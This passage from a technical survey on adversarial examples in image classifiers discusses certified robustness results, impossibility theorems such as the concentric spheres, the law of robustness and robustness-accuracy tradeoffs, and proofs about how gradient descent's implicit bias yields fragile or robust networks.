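| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | L∞, 1/255 | Interval bounds, De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Lipschitz limit, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
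| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | Lipschitz limit, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 64% |

The L2 budget of 36/255 is in most respects much smaller than the L∞ budget of 8/255, despite the larger number. Spreading the L2 budget evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about 0.65/255.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is 40.39%, while the record under AutoAttack is 74.97%, set by Wu and colleagues' transformer. Much of this gap comes from network size and training data. Melis and colleagues' teacher, a seven-layer network trained without the millions of synthetic images used for the record, reached only 41.99% under attack. Still, certified networks have not been able to grow as the record networks have, at least with interval bounds, because the bounds become looser with depth.

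At an L2 budget of 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 63%, while accuracy under attack is 85% or 86%. The gap is widest for L∞ changes on ImageNet, where the best network has 71.0% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. The certified accuracy is 14.12%, for a budget of 1/255 and much smaller images.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. If a network confidently calls a cat a dog, the wrong answer can have a large certified radius. Researchers know the correct labels, so they can exclude such cases when they compute certified accuracy, but a deployed system does not have those labels.

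Each certificate also covers only inputs within a certain radius of one picture, and shifting that picture sideways by one pixel will often take it outside the radius. High certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures does not guarantee high accuracy on photographs from another source. If a network labels a patch of static "airplane", that label can be certified too.

Smoothing has other drawbacks. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a perturbation inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate too high for security-critical uses.

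A mathematically sound guarantee can fail when implemented in software. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a program for certifying Lipschitz-limited networks. Flaws in the program let a model appear certified on 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimate too low and the certified radius too large. Rounding errors can cause similar problems.

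### Whether the guarantees come from a new bias

A Lipschitz limit seems to be a clear case of a new inductive bias, because it excludes steep functions. In the ten-point example, suppose the score can change by at most 1 per centimetre. The points are 1 mm from the height rule's boundary, so that rule can give them a lead of only 0.1. The left-right rule can give every point a lead of at least 10, so a loss that rewards large leads will favour it.

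The limit alone would not be enough, because the height rule still satisfies it and a loss that requires only correct answers does not penalize that rule. More generally, a score equal to the distance from the boundary never has a slope above 1, so in principle the limit does not exclude any decision boundary. The new preference comes from combining the limit with a loss that rewards a wide margin. Brau and colleagues point out that, in practice, a limited network trained without such a loss can have certificates that are correct but close to zero.

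Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit on the vote shares after Φ⁻¹ has converted them, and this limit depends only on σ. Smoothing can remove thin slivers of a wrong class, because a region much narrower than the noise rarely wins the vote. But Cohen and colleagues proved that it does not change a two-class linear classifier. With noise of 1 cm, the height rule gets 54% of noisy copies right, and the formula gives a radius of 1 mm, the same as before smoothing. Training on noisy copies, a form of data augmentation, does by contrast favour the left-right rule, which gets practically all of them right.

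The certified results support the weak form of the bias claim, and masked gradients cannot explain them. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet's certified accuracy is about 4.5 points higher than that of the best interval-trained ReLU network, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at such sizes. At 2/255, SortNet is about eight points behind, so neither design has the better bias at every perturbation size. Data matters at least as much. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set of one of their CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%, although the architecture stayed the same.

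## Theorems on whether vulnerability can be avoided

A certificate covers one classifier and one picture, but other theorems cover every classifier, or every learning algorithm, for a given kind of data. If such a theorem applied to photographs, no change of inductive bias could remove the vulnerability it describes. However, each theorem depends on assumptions about the data that photographs may not satisfy.

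### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial problem with a simple correct rule. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

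They then attacked it with PGD, but moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step so its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average only 0.18 from the nearest error, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

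Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the errors cover 1% of the sphere. Of all regions that size, the one farthest from the average point is a round cap around a pole.
2. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator. With 500 dimensions, a random point is typically only 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below it.
3. A cap that covers 1% of the surface must therefore start at a height of just 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. Most points are about that close to it.

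On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the center, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, even an error rate of one in 10 million limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far from the best possible for such a low error rate.

The theorem holds for any learner that makes some errors, but it doesn't explain why the learner makes them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, pointed out that a robust classifier for the spheres is easy to build. It only has to compare each point's distance from the centre with a threshold such as 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is robust on these data.

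Gilmer and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that the vulnerability comes from the learner. They trained a second network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so it could represent the correct rule exactly. With an unlimited supply of new points, it found a perfect solution. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but the ellipsoid was the wrong length along most of its 500 axes. When they started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, as training lowered the average loss while the worst loss rose.

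The theorem explains less about real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate alone cannot explain why they were so close.

### Classes spread through the space of pictures

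Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to a cube, where each input value runs from 0 to 1 as in a digital picture. Their theorem applies to any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. With ten classes, at least nine qualify. For an L2 budget of ε, the share of the class's pictures that are either misclassified or open to attack is at least

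1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the class's highest density relative to that of pictures spread evenly over the cube. The proof starts from the region that the classifier assigns to other labels, which fills at least half of the cube. Extending this region by ε in every direction covers almost all of the cube. Only pictures in the small remainder are safe, and a class can have many pictures there only if it is very concentrated.

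For an evenly spread class, U is 1, and a budget ε of 1 makes at least 99.97% of its pictures vulnerable, however many dimensions there are. But if every value in a class of CIFAR-10-sized pictures stays between 0.25 and 0.75, the class fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4, which is enough to change every value by a third of the full range. Real photographs are far more concentrated still, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

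The formula is also weak for L∞ attacks. At the usual budget of 8/255, it gives a negative number even when U is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found that some regions of the cube do expand that slowly, so the weakness is not just a flaw in their proof.

Shafahi and colleagues then tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that doubling a picture's width and height doubles the L2 perturbation needed to fool every classifier, so the best possible robustness does not get worse. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool at higher resolution, which the researchers blamed on the training process.

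Vulnerability also depended on the data. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that classifiers can't be made as robust when the classes are more varied. They call the question in their title, whether adversarial examples are inevitable, ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and because nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

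*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) starts from a theorem that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small part of the space. If photographs meet this condition, the impossibility theorems do not rule out a robust classifier for them, but the classes could still be too close together for one to exist. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

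### Random noise around real pictures

Ford and colleagues avoided the problem of not knowing how photographs are distributed. They took a real photograph and considered all the copies that result from adding Gaussian noise to it. The distribution of these copies is known exactly, so a geometric theorem applies without further assumptions. If the classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then half of the copies have an error within a distance of

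−σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the limit is 0.23, the same distance as in the earlier calculation with a flat boundary. Here the boundary can have any shape, because a flat one is the best case for the classifier.

However, the theorem measures distance from a noisy copy, not from the clean photograph. For clean photographs, Ford and colleagues had to rely on experiments, which mostly found distances close to those for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet example, the network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies in a particular way. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error 0.246 from the photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. When the attack could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, so the flat-boundary estimate can also be far from the actual distance.

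Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy pictures, as the theorem requires if noisy copies are to be farther from errors. Several defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve this accuracy, so testing on noise can help expose them. Errors on noisy pictures are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy pictures correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

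### More examples than accuracy needs

A learner may also lack the data to find a robust rule. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. Each entry of θ is about 1 in size, but noise with a standard deviation of order d^¼ spreads the points widely around the centres.

One labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. The learner uses the example, with its sign reversed if it belongs to the second class, as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the d products of weights and inputs. An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by choosing the sign of each input change based on the sign of the corresponding weight. The attack shifts the score by about ε·d^(5/4), while a typical score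 is of order d, so a tiny ε of order 1/d^(1/4) is enough to change the classification.

Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n and weakens the attack by the same factor. To withstand a given ε, the learner needs n of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. With too few examples, even the best estimate of each entry of θ is smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract that estimate from the input and remove all the learner's information about the class. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, but the constants are unknown, so we can't directly estimate how many pictures a network needs.

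This lower bound assumes that θ is random, so no inductive bias can favour the right value in advance. In Schmidt and colleagues' second example, where every input value is −1 or 1, a suitable bias can help greatly. A linear learner needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but a learner that first rounds each value to −1 or 1 removes small perturbations, so a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed.

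CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. An adversarially trained network classified all of the attacked training pictures correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. A shortage of data would produce this gap and would also help explain why millions of synthetic pictures later raised robust accuracy so much.

### When accuracy depends on fragile patterns

In some problems, an attacker can move examples from two classes to the same point, so every classifier must get some of them wrong, even with unlimited training data. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such limits, which apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs, from the geometric theorems, which assume some error rate.

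*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which the two goals conflict. The label is −1 or 1. One input matches the label 95% of the time, and a small perturbation cannot reverse it. Each of d other inputs is almost pure noise, with an average slightly above zero when the label is 1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. If d is 10,000 and these averages are 0.03 and −0.03, adding up the weak inputs gives the right label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.06 can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, or the reverse, so that together the weak inputs point to the wrong label.

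Take any classifier with 99% clean accuracy:

- In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong input points to the wrong label and the weak ones to the right label. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak inputs in at least four fifths of these cases.
- After the attack, 95% of examples have a strong input that is right and weak inputs that are wrong. To the classifier, they look just like the 5% of ordinary examples with the opposite label.
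- It therefore follows the weak inputs again in at least four fifths of these cases, and now it is wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong input has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, so the best choice depends on whether there is an attacker. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear learner relies on the fragile inputs, while adversarial training makes it rely on the strong one.

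The example has no rule that is both 99% accurate and robust, because it was designed that way. Whether photographs also lack such a rule is an empirical question.

### Robust rules that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why known classifiers fail to resist adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the data explanation. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only with the logarithm of N. But testing all the candidates could take exponentially long.

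A constructed classification task shows that computation can be the obstacle to learning a robust rule. The task has a fragile rule that is easy to learn and a robust one that is hidden. One input coordinate reveals the label, but an attacker can overwrite that coordinate. The robust difference between the classes lies in a few randomly chosen directions, and in all other directions both classes look like the same Gaussian noise. Even in the chosen directions, many simple statistics of the two classes match.

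The proof covers learners that use only averages over the data, such as the average gradient in gradient descent. Such a learner must query exponentially many averages to find any robust rule for this task, even though a modest number of examples contains enough information to find one. Most, but not all, known learning methods work this way.

A second paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removed that restriction by assuming that a certain number-theory problem is hard. One class consists of truly random bits, and the other of bits from a generator with a secret key. A computer with the key can quickly tell the classes apart, even after changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves, but no efficient learner can do much better than guess without it. Adding a feature that gives away the label again makes ordinary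 accuracy easy to achieve, while robustness remains hard.

In both tasks the robust rule is hard to learn. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks where even running a robust rule takes too long. All of these tasks are artificial, so they prove only that such obstacles are possible. Nobody has shown that an ordinary task, such as robustly telling cats from dogs, is hard in the way that breaking a code is.

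### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(nd/p)

Four assumptions are needed. The labels must be partly random, and the network must fit them more closely than it could by learning only their predictable part. The network's weights must not be extremely large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as happens on a high-dimensional sphere.

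For labels of −1 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L, before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, it can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. One of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The chance that the function fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
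4. This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If the inputs are rescaled to a length of about 1, a network with 11 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 3.7, and one with 154 million could have a constant of about 1. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about 50,000 parameters, or one per picture.

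The calculation leaves out constants that greatly change the result. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves a version of the law with a factor of at most 1/512 in front, which lowers the guaranteed minimum for the smaller network from 3.7 to below 0.01. The law is therefore more useful for understanding how robustness scales with network size than for assessing a particular network.

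The right value of d is uncertain too. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated d at about 10 for a single CIFAR-10 class. With d = 10, nd is only 500,000, and a network with 11 million parameters is large enough. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions. Their speculative estimate for ImageNet was 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robust networks had at the time.

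Recent extensions relax some of the assumptions:

- **Large weights.** Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks cannot escape it this way, apart from a logarithmic factor.
- **Less regular data.** Peter's version allows inputs with more extreme values, but the full law then holds only if the network has no more than a few dozen parameters per example. An 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 is well past that point. The weaker bound that remains is of order n√d/p, or about 0.25 before constants instead of 3.7. An earlier paper, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), drops the isoperimetry assumption altogether and also gets weaker bounds.
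- **Classification.** The original law is about fitting numbers. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it to classifiers and again finds that fitting the data stably takes on the order of nd parameters.

Even where the law applies, size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Peter cites a 2023 result in which one kind of model stays fragile however large it gets, while another becomes robust at about nd parameters, so the choice of learner still matters. The law also doesn't apply to a learner that stops before it fits the noise, which is similar to the remedy for robust overfitting.

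### Networks that have not been trained

Some proofs show that networks can be vulnerable before any training, when their weights are random. For example, a single linear unit might have random weights that form a vector of length about 1. A CIFAR-10-sized input whose values are each about 1 in size has a length of about 55, but the products of the weights and input values mostly cancel, so the output is only about 1 in size. A perturbation of length about 1 along the weight vector can therefore bring the output to zero, although it is about 55 times shorter than the input.

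Researchers have proved similar results for networks with many layers. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof that the Lipschitz constant of untrained networks grows with the number of inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, using a geometric theorem about rotations.

Training cannot be the cause of this fragility, but the learner's inductive bias can, because it includes the architecture and the random starting weights. An untrained network has no useful accuracy to lose, and training could in principle remove the fragility, so applying these proofs to trained networks requires a further argument about what gradient descent does to the weights.

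### The example of human vision

People recognise photographs accurately and rarely notice the perturbations that fool networks. If human vision is a robust classifier, any theorem that rules out robust classifiers must depend on an assumption that is false for photographs.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn apply this reply to a 2018 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues. The theorem assumes that a generator produces pictures from lists of Gaussian random numbers. It shows that no classifier can withstand all changes of length about 1 to those numbers. If the generator magnifies changes by at most L, the matching change to the picture has a length of at most about L, so the theorem is alarming if L is small. But people seem to be robust, so L is probably so large for real photographs that the perturbations the theorem guarantees are not small.

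The same reply counts against the idea that photographs fill the cube evenly, and against the idea that a robust rule takes too long to run, since people recognise pictures quickly. It is weaker against the theorems about learning. Human vision comes from evolution and years of experience, so it does not show that a network could learn an equally robust rule from 50,000 small pictures. Human vision is also consistent with the law of robustness, which allows a smooth fit if the network is large enough.

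Tsipras and colleagues add that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a much more robust classifier is possible, but not that such a classifier could match the best networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

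## Theorems on which solution gradient descent chooses

A learner's bias can be at fault only if a more robust network was available. For some artificial data, researchers can specify every weight of such a network, and they have proved that training ends at a fragile one instead. Nobody can yet specify such a network for photographs.

### A margin in the space of weights

The proofs concern two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(w·x + b), with its own weights w and threshold b. The network's score f(x) is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and a positive score means class 1.

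Most of the proofs study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights θ then follow a smooth path:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

The loss on an example x with label y is exp(−y·f(x)), or the logistic loss, which behaves in the same way when scores are large. Neither ever reaches zero. Once the network gets every training example right, larger weights always lower the loss further, so the weights grow forever. Their direction does settle, meaning the proportions between them. Lyu and Li in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky in 2020 proved that it heads for a solution of this problem:

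minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Strictly, gradient flow heads for a KKT point of the problem, which meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the global minimum. The goal is to get large scores from small weights, so gradient flow favours a large margin relative to the size of the weights.

For a linear classifier, this margin is also a distance in input space. The boundary lies |w·x|/‖w‖ from x, so the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 put the boundary as far as possible from the closest example. In a network with hidden units, a large margin need not mean a large distance. The network can keep its weights smaller by using one unit for many groups of examples, but that unit then responds to changes in the direction of each group.

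### Robust networks that training misses

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, considered training examples that are nearly orthogonal, meaning almost at right angles to one another. Each has length √d, where d is the number of inputs. They constructed a robust network by giving each example its own unit, with a threshold that keeps the unit at zero for all the other examples. If the examples are almost exactly orthogonal, changing the network's answer on one of them takes a perturbation of at least about √d/4.

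They then proved that every KKT point is fragile. If n examples are split fairly evenly between the classes, an attacker can change the network's answer on all of them by subtracting a single perturbation, of length order √(d/n), from one class and adding it to the other. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on every network that gradient flow could reach, however wide. The theorem therefore reproduces both the transfer of adversarial examples between networks and the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in experiments.

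The theorem covers only training examples, and in 3,072 dimensions there can be at most about 1,000 of them, even if they are exactly orthogonal. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation fooled networks trained on far more examples than there were dimensions.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by replacing the single points with k clusters. The cluster centres are nearly orthogonal and have length √d, and Gaussian noise scatters the examples around them. All examples in a cluster share a label. The theorems cover new examples as well as the training set:

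- Gradient flow finds a network that is accurate on new examples, even if it has far more weights than training examples.
- A network with one unit per cluster is also accurate and withstands every perturbation shorter than √d/8.
- At every KKT point, one perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) changes the answer on almost all new examples.

This setting rules out several rival explanations. The classes are far apart, so geometry does not force errors close to the data, and there are enough examples to learn from. The network can be arbitrarily wide, so it does not lack the parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law requires. If the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is just as accurate on the same data and harder to fool, requiring a perturbation of order √d.

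### Feature averaging

These proofs show that every network gradient flow could approach is fragile, but they don't describe the weights of those networks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed gradient descent step by step from small random weights, training only the first layer. They proved that the weights of every unit that pushes the output toward class 1 become nearly proportional to the average of all the class 1 centres. The same holds for the class −1 units and the class −1 centres.

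Each time an example activates a unit of its own class, gradient descent adds a small multiple of that example to the unit's weights. Over many examples the noise mostly cancels, leaving the cluster centres. If the network fits one cluster less well than the others, the loss on that cluster stays higher and its examples contribute more to each update, so the clusters' contributions even out. With only two labels, distinguishing between clusters of the same class does not in itself reduce the loss.

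An example without noise shows why averaging is fragile. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, and ten orthogonal centres μ₁ to μ₁₀, each of length √3,072, or about 55.4. The first five belong to class 1 and the other five to class −1. Apart from a constant factor, the averaging network is

f(x) = ReLU((μ₁ + … + μ₅)·x) − ReLU((μ₆ + … + μ₁₀)·x)

1. At μ₁, the first term is μ₁·μ₁ = 3,072, because the other products are zero. The second term is 0, so the answer is class 1.
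2. The attacker subtracts a tenth of each of the first five centres and adds a tenth of each of the other five.
3. Each subtraction lowers the first term by about 307, and each addition raises the second by the same amount. Both terms are now 1,536 and the score is zero. Any further step in this direction gives the wrong class.
4. The perturbation has ten pieces at right angles, each about 5.5 long. Its total length is 5.5 × √10, or about 17.5, which is √(d/k).

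The effects of the ten pieces on the score add up in full, while their combined length grows only with the square root of the number of pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument relies on the same arithmetic.

A rule that picks the nearest centre is much harder to fool. Two centres are √(2 × 3,072), or about 78, apart, so the attacker has to move the input half that distance, about 39. After the perturbation of 17.5, the rule still picks μ₁, because the input's inner product with μ₁ is 2,765, compared with 307 for each centre of the other class.

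Gradient flow would favour averaging here because it needs smaller weights. The averaging network can give every centre a score of 1 or −1 with squared weights that add up to about 0.16. A network with one unit per centre and thresholds halfway has a total of about 20, mostly because the thresholds count as weights. Without thresholds, its total is 0.36, still more than twice that of the averaging network, and a perturbation of about 23 can then fool it.

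Li and colleagues found the predicted averages in an experiment with these dimensions, 1,000 examples and a lot of noise. The averages still appeared with 50,000 examples, with centres of unequal length, and with centres slightly off a right angle. Averaging required small starting weights and small steps. But Frei and colleagues' theorem does not depend on the starting weights, so a network that doesn't learn neat averages may still be fragile.

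### Naming the clusters

The same algorithm finds a robust network if the labels name the clusters. Li and colleagues gave the network ten outputs, one per cluster, each with its own units. An example from cluster 2 now pushes output 2 up and output 1 down, so training penalizes the units of output 1 for responding to μ₂. They proved that each unit ends up aligned with a single cluster centre. Adding the probabilities of the five clusters in each class turns the network back into a two-class classifier. This classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible up to a constant factor.

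A network can fit all ten labels with almost no loss and still be fragile. In one such network, the unit for μ₁ has the weights 2μ₁ + μ₂ + μ₃ + μ₄ + μ₅, and the other units follow the same pattern. In the noise-free example, a perturbation of about 28 makes this network choose the wrong class, and the perturbation needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the number of clusters k grows. Gradient descent does not arrive at this network. So its implicit bias leads to a fragile network with two labels and a robust one with ten, which counts against the strong form of the bias claim. On these data, changing the labels is enough to make the trained network robust, without changing the learning algorithm.

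Adversarial training also helped on the artificial data. It worked best with an L2 budget of 40, close to half the distance between two centres. Compared with training on cluster labels, the units moved less completely towards single centres and the network was slightly less robust.

To test real images, Li and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into its first five and last five classes, and MNIST into odd and even digits. They trained one ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on the two coarse labels and another on the ten original labels, then converted the second network's predictions to the coarse labels. Under PGD attacks with various L2 budgets, the network trained on ten labels was more robust on both datasets.

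They also looked for the averages themselves, by taking a network already trained on CIFAR-10, replacing its last layer with two-layer ReLU units, and comparing the weights of those units with the typical internal signal for each class. With two labels of five classes each, every unit matched all five classes under its label about equally, whereas with ten labels each unit mostly matched one class. This is weaker evidence about pictures than it may seem, because the earlier training had already sorted the pictures into clusters.

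Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks also train on the ten original labels, and their robust accuracy is 0.0% at the usual budget. If averaging explains their fragility too, it must happen among patterns within a class, such as the parts of a dog, and preventing it would require labels for those patterns. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on labelled object parts improved robustness.

### Changing the activation function

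Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the hidden units. They replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version:

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, raised to the power p − 1. A unit's output is therefore unchanged for an example that lies exactly in the direction of its weights, while it is much smaller for one that lies only roughly in that direction.

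Early in training, while the weights are still tiny, gradient flow turns each unit towards directions that increase its total response to its own class. Take a class with five orthogonal clusters, and let all centres and weights have length 1. The average direction has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.447, with each centre. The total responses to the five centres are:

| Power p | Unit pointing at the average | Unit pointing at one centre |
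|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 |

With an ordinary ReLU, gradient descent favours the average direction over the direction of a single centre. At p = 2 it favours neither direction, and above that it favours a single centre. But if p is too large, most units hardly respond to any input and training stalls.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved that a network with one such unit per centre is robust, but only conjectured that training would find it. They supported the conjecture with experiments and a partial proof. The full proof came a year later: Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, showed that for any p above 2, gradient flow comes close to this network if the clusters are tight enough. (GMMs are Gaussian mixture models, the kind of clustered data used here.)

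On the scale of the ten-cluster example, the trained network withstands perturbations of size up to almost 39. No classifier could do much better, because an attacker using perturbations half as long as the distance between centres can defeat any classifier on at least half the examples.

This is about as direct as support for the weak form can be. Changing one function inside the network moves the decision boundary from close to the data to nearly as far away as possible, with the same inputs and labels and no attacked examples added. Min and Vidal also tried other changes to the learner on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, but a four-layer ReLU network, a network with the smooth tanh activation and a linear classifier all failed to become robust.

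The 2025 proof uses a squared loss and requires each unit to start clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random starting weights in high dimensions do not meet that condition, but in experiments, training from random weights still produced the robust network.

The 2024 tests on real pictures were small. For two-layer networks that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even, a higher p raised accuracy under L∞ attacks, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with a ReLU. The units had not learned the individual digits, so the theorem does not explain this gain. Min and Vidal suspect the network kept more distinct patterns in its internal signals. Finding out whether altered activations or architectures help large networks requires experiments.

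### A good destination, reached slowly

Gradient flow can also head for the best boundary and take too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied about the smallest case there is. The inputs are single numbers, and the training set has two examples, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label 1. The network has two ReLU units:

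f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1 on each side. Once the network classifies both examples correctly, gradient flow tends towards that boundary, and so does gradient descent with ordinary steps. In the late stage of training, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero, so the boundary can approach 0 only if the denominator keeps growing. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so the weights grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps t, and the gap to the best margin shrinks like 1/ln t.

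About 10% of successful runs in the simulation reached a numerator of 1 or more. If the numerator settles at 1 and the step size is 0.05, as in the simulation, gradient descent needs roughly 100,000 steps to bring the boundary within 0.1 of the best position and roughly 10⁴⁴ steps to bring it within 0.01.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, which is true for the last hundredth, but a network with 90% of the best margin is still robust for most purposes. They also prove a lower bound on the gap at each step, which holds with constant probability under a standard way of choosing starting weights. After a million steps of size 0.05, this bound is only about 0.012. The actual gap can be larger, but the proof does not show that training for a practical length of time leaves a network highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

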